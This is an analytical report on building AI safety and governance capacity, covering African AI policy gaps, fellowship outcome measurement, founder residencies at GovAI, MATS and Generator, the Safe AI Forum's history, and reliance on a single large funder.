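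According to Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and Kenya and Nigeria had bills before parliament. They found that one of the Nigerian bills provides for risk assessment but doesn't sort risks into levels, and lacks the technical specifications needed for its ethical standards. Critics of the Kenyan bill say it has no effective means of enforcement. An official with some technical training could help fix faults like these before the bills pass.

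The longer-term shortages are harder to fix. Okolo and Raji describe universities without advanced computers, up-to-date courses or specialist teachers, and say that higher pay and better resources draw researchers abroad. Only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. A fellowship for officials can't train the evaluators a national institute would need, and a country that did train a few might lose them to employers in London or San Francisco.

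Without an institute, a health ministry in Nairobi that wanted to know whether a new model could break into a hospital network could still take some useful steps:

- Read the tests that AISI and others publish, and work out which results apply to the software that Kenyan hospitals use.
- Make suppliers show test results as a condition of a contract, including tests in local languages and under local conditions.
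- Pay a university team to run smaller tests on open-source models, which need no company's permission.
- Share the cost of evaluators with neighbouring countries. The African Union's AI strategy of 2024 already calls for regional collaboration.

None of this gives the ministry access to a model before release or with its safeguards off. This approach would also depend on foreign institutes continuing to publish, which CAISI has stopped doing. A developer has little reason to give a country with a small market the access that AISI struggled to keep in 2026, so several countries asking together would probably have a better chance.

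### What the programmes measured

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has tracked its fellows' work more closely than the effects of that work. Its 2025 advertisement, *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, required the first cohort to produce at least three pieces of work and a progress report halfway through. All six memos were published, so the fellowship does get people to finish. FAS has also noted similarities between government plans and its own proposals, but these don't show who influenced whom.

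IST's announcement of its first cohort gives the number of applicants and the members' employers. It came out in April, too early for any results, since the programme was due to end this month. Imperial's account of its final session describes the fellows' projects and presentations but mentions no test of what they had learned and no follow-up on what they did later. CIPIT's announcement describes only who the Strathmore fellowship is for and what it covers.

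Imperial's omission is a little awkward, because the same session taught fellows ways to evaluate AI projects that would also work for a training course. Government specialists advised them to record a baseline before introducing a system, to use randomised methods where they could, and to ask staff how long a task took last week instead of how much time they thought they had saved.

A knowledge test would be easy to add, since GovAI already makes participants in its evening course pass an oral exam. Before the course, IST could give members a made-up proposal for an early-warning system with ten hidden faults, then give them a different one of similar difficulty afterwards. If members found four faults the first time and eight the second, they would have learned something useful. The course's effect on later decisions is harder to check because so much nuclear policy is secret, but IST could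 ask members a year later whether they had changed a contract, a briefing or an exercise because of the course, and ask their managers whether they agreed.

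## Residencies that start new organisations

Many people who finish a research fellowship still have to find an employer, unlike the officials who take courses like IST's. Several nonprofits now pay people to start organisations or run projects. GovAI offers founders a salaried year and about $150,000 to test an idea. MATS plans to support up to 30 independent researchers a year, some of them founders. The Generator Residency trains people to manage projects rather than do research. All three programmes are too new to judge by their results, but the experience of older start-ups suggests that much of the difficulty comes after the first grant.

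The case for these residencies rests on the claim that fellowships train more junior researchers than there are jobs for. If that is right, another fellowship mostly adds to the number of people competing for those jobs, and the field needs more employers and more people who can run them. MATS's *Founding and Field Building*, an advertisement for a 10-week programme for founders and managers, also says that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to lead them, and that the available money is growing faster than organisations' ability to use it.

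If experienced managers are the scarcest people, however, starting many small organisations could make the shortage worse. Ten organisations with five staff each need ten directors and ten sets of accounts, whereas an existing institute could take on the same 50 people with a handful of new team leaders. Starting an organisation makes more sense when no existing one will do the work, or when the founder wouldn't have become a manager anywhere else.

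### A salaried year at GovAI

*Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (GovAI, 2026) describes a 12-month job for founders at GovAI, typically paying £70,000 to £113,500 in London or $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington. GovAI's partner funders separately provide about $150,000 in seed money. Senior staff regularly discuss the idea with the founder, and GovAI introduces the founder to funders, possible co-founders and early recruits. The result can be a nonprofit, a business or a project inside an existing organisation, and GovAI takes no stake in it.

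The residency has no application deadline. GovAI reads expressions of interest as they arrive, aims to answer the promising ones within two weeks, and tries to decide within six weeks of the first conversation. Its London research fellowship takes about three months from deadline to decision. Even on the residency's faster schedule, someone who answered the July 2026 advertisement immediately might have waited until mid-September for a decision, and would still be in the first few months of the residency year.

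GovAI lists organisations it would like someone to start, including:

- "Secure America", which would put security engineers inside hospitals, water systems and other essential services. These places often know what protection they need but lack the budget or staff time to install it.
- A version of TechCongress for places with few such schemes, such as Britain, the EU institutions, Taiwan and South Korea.
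- A group that quickly writes "proto-standards" on narrow questions, such as how hard it should be to get round a frontier model's safeguards. Companies could adopt them voluntarily and governments could draw on them when making policy.
- An evaluator for models slightly behind the frontier, because many existing evaluators turn down requests to test these before release.

The first two would do the most for public bodies because they would place people inside them. A test showing that a model can break into a hospital's network is of little use if the hospital has nobody free to fix the network.

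GovAI wants the founder to have either launched something or deliberately decided not to by the end of the year. Letting founders stop is sensible, since the year costs far less than several years of grants to a weak organisation.

### The MATS Residency

MATS's new residency, described in *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, is for more experienced people than its 12-week fellowship is. It offers $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months, with no preset limit on computing power. Residents work from offices in London, Berkeley or Washington for at least a third of the time. They choose their own research and can ask people at AISI, CAISI and the AI companies for advice.

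The top salary at MATS is nearly 50% higher than the most AISI pays its technical staff. A senior researcher could earn more at MATS than in government, keep more independence, and avoid government vetting. Some residents may later take their skills to public bodies, but MATS will also compete with those bodies for researchers.

MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* divides the residency into three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people moving into AI safety from another field, including professors, diplomats and cyber security specialists. Anchor gives established safety researchers one or two years of independence. Incubation is for individuals or teams who want to start a new line of research. MATS would welcome their founding an organisation to pursue it but doesn't require this.

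Incubation residents must submit a rationale for what they want to found, a plan for oversight and publication, and a 90-day plan that states when they would stop or change direction. After each block of work, typically 12 weeks, MATS staff and advisers review the evidence of progress, according to MATS's *How it works*. A founder might write, for example, that she will stop if no developer has agreed by day 90 to let her test a model, a condition that is easier to set honestly before she has hired anyone.

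MATS planned to choose its first residents by the end of 2026 and says they will start early next year. They will probably create few jobs at first. If ten of a year's 30 residents try to found an organisation, half succeed, and each new organisation employs five people, that makes 25 jobs. The summer 2026 MATS fellowship alone had 120 fellows. If the surplus of juniors is real, existing organisations will have to grow to absorb most of it.

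### Generator, M3 and Longitude

The Generator Residency is for "generalists", people who recruit, manage projects and run organisations. Two nonprofits, Kairos and Constellation, held the first residency in Berkeley in summer 2026. Residents spent three months on projects with guidance from experienced staff in the field. According to the Effective Altruism website, they received housing, travel and a stipend of $6,000 a month, so stipends for the whole cohort came to just under $500,000.

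*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the residents' work. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety about their difficulties, then began piloting a series of management workshops. He says new managers in the field typically get no training for the job. Matt Handzel became chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who is starting a new organisation, and spent most of his time recruiting.

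At least half the residents worked on projects to recruit, train or place other people. Two of those projects, M3 and the Longitude DC Intensive, have since become standalone programmes.

Fernando Smith's M3 was a "mentorless matching platform for AI security" in the summer, but by November Larkin listed it as a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. The plan may have changed, or the fellowship may work by matching people to projects. Public bodies badly need senior security professionals, who can probably manage without mentors, whose scarcity limits the growth of other fellowships.

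Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis founded Longitude, which brings 15 early- and mid-career technical AI safety professionals to Washington for eight days. They learn the basics of US AI policy and how to communicate it, meet people who work on it, and plan their next steps. According to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, participants also get support with the move into policy afterwards. The founders argue that the US government will be a primary actor in the arrival of transformative AI, and that far too few technical people are working to improve the government's ability to deal with it.

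Eight days may be enough for a researcher to decide whether to spend a year as a Horizon fellow, though not to become a policy adviser. M3 and Longitude both supply people, but a field with too few employers also needs new organisations to hire them. It is a little odd, then, that a residency for builders has so far produced so many new ways into the field.

### From GovAI to the Safe AI Forum

The Safe AI Forum is a better example of a new employer. It runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and other countries. Its director, Fynn Heide, previously studied Chinese AI policy as a GovAI research scholar, according to *Fynn Heide*, a profile by the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

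Heide and Conor McGurk helped FAR.AI develop the first dialogue, in Oxford, and then founded the forum as a project within FAR.AI. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* says the forum began to separate from FAR.AI in the second half of 2024. FAR.AI announced the forum's independence the following May, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), so the separation probably took several months.

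The forum has raised money from outside the small group of AI safety donors. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, the second grant coming from the foundation's programme on democracy, rights and governance. Both grants were for 12 months, and the second was half the size of the first, so even a fairly successful start-up has to keep raising money for the following year.

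The forum hires remotely through Deel, which handles employment in over 160 countries, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Fellow Safe AI Forum*. This lets a small nonprofit recruit people who know China well wherever they live. The forum also gets research help through MATS, where one of the forum's researchers offers fellows one to two hours of supervision a week on topics such as how countries could report AI incidents to each other and investigate them together (MATS's *Safe AI Forum*).

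The evidence of influence on governments is thin. SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), a page on a Singapore government website, lists Heide as a contributor to the country's AI conference that year. An official evidently thought his views were worth hearing, but this is much weaker evidence of influence than a government adopting a proposal.

GovAI alumni also founded Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations for frontier AI companies, as well as reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise and improve. GovAI does not mention any government clients in its description of the organisation.

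### After the seed grant

A new nonprofit first needs a legal entity to operate under. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity accepts donations for the project and handles its payroll, accounts and legal compliance. FAR.AI did this for the Safe AI Forum, and GovAI helps its founders find a sponsor. A founder can then begin work before she has set up her own charity, though she depends on the sponsor until she does.

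The founder also needs a second funder quite soon. At GovAI's Washington salaries, $150,000 would pay one experienced employee for about a year. Because grants can take five months or more to arrive, a founder whose money lasts 12 months has to apply by month seven, when she may have little to show.

Model access is harder to buy because a new evaluator has no record that would persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to share an unreleased model, and it can't build that record without models to test. GovAI's idea of an evaluator for slightly weaker models might avoid this problem, because the developers of those models are already asking for tests.

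Finally, someone has to manage the staff, and founders who do this well have often learned it outside a residency. Lisa Thiergart, who founded the AI security group SL5 Task Force, took part in MATS in 2023. But she had also created and led a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and been a senior director at IST, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. MATS deserves some credit for her organisation, but probably not most of it.

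### One large funder

Coefficient Giving is the field's largest funder, but its exact share is uncertain. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, estimates that it provides about 60% of external AI safety funding, based on $336 million in grants, but this estimate is unverified and probably out of date. The same site estimates that Coefficient Giving spent about $50 million on AI safety in 2024, which would be only a quarter of the roughly $200 million a year implied by the Paris Peace Forum's references. These figures cover different years and perhaps different kinds of work, so they don't show whether the share is closer to a quarter or a half.

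Tax filings are more reliable, though each covers only one organisation. Horizon's filings trace 39% of its money to Coefficient Giving's main donors but don't show where most of the rest originally came from.

A big donor can collapse, as FTX did. A less dramatic risk is that one funder's opinion of an idea decides whether anyone tries it. GovAI receives money from Coefficient Giving and doesn't name the partner funders behind its seed grants. If Coefficient Giving is one of them, it could help fund the founder's salary, the first grant and the second. A founder it turns down has few other funders to approach, and they may treat its refusal as a bad sign.

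The number of options is growing slowly. In June 2026, Longview, another grantmaker, was "rapidly scaling" its grants and hiring up to three people to make them in US AI policy alone, according to its *US AI Policy Grantmaker*. Adding funders like Packard would help more, since they judge projects by different standards and don't depend on the same donors.

### Duplication and company clients

One objection to new groups is that they duplicate the work of existing ones. FAR.AI described its mission as overlapping with the Safe AI Forum's. Longitude partly overlaps with Horizon's workshop and GovAI's evening course. The residencies also overlap with each other, since Constellation's *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight* describes a year-long salaried post that is also open to entrepreneurs.

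Longitude's founders would presumably answer that there is room for another programme because so few technical researchers go into policy. That is fair as long as the programmes reach different people. Some overlap is also useful in testing, where a second evaluator can catch the first one's mistakes. Where overlap is wasteful, mergers can end it. Timaeus and Simplex, two research groups co-founded by MATS fellows, have since joined larger organisations. Funders could encourage more such mergers, which would also reduce the number of managers needed.

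The objection to company clients is stronger, because Trajectory Labs sells to the firms whose models most need independent checks. An evaluator that depends on a few such customers has a reason not to embarrass them. Training environments could also make a model more capable as well as safer.

Safety tests that a company uses during development may help it fix a fault long before an outsider could report it. Selling these tests also frees a start-up from relying on one philanthropist, but makes it depend on companies that have a direct interest in the findings. A supplier like Trajectory Labs can therefore be useful to a developer without being the right body to tell a government whether the developer's model is safe. Public contracts are a third source of income, and the EU AI Office's €9 million tender for technical help shows that at least one regulator will pay for the work.
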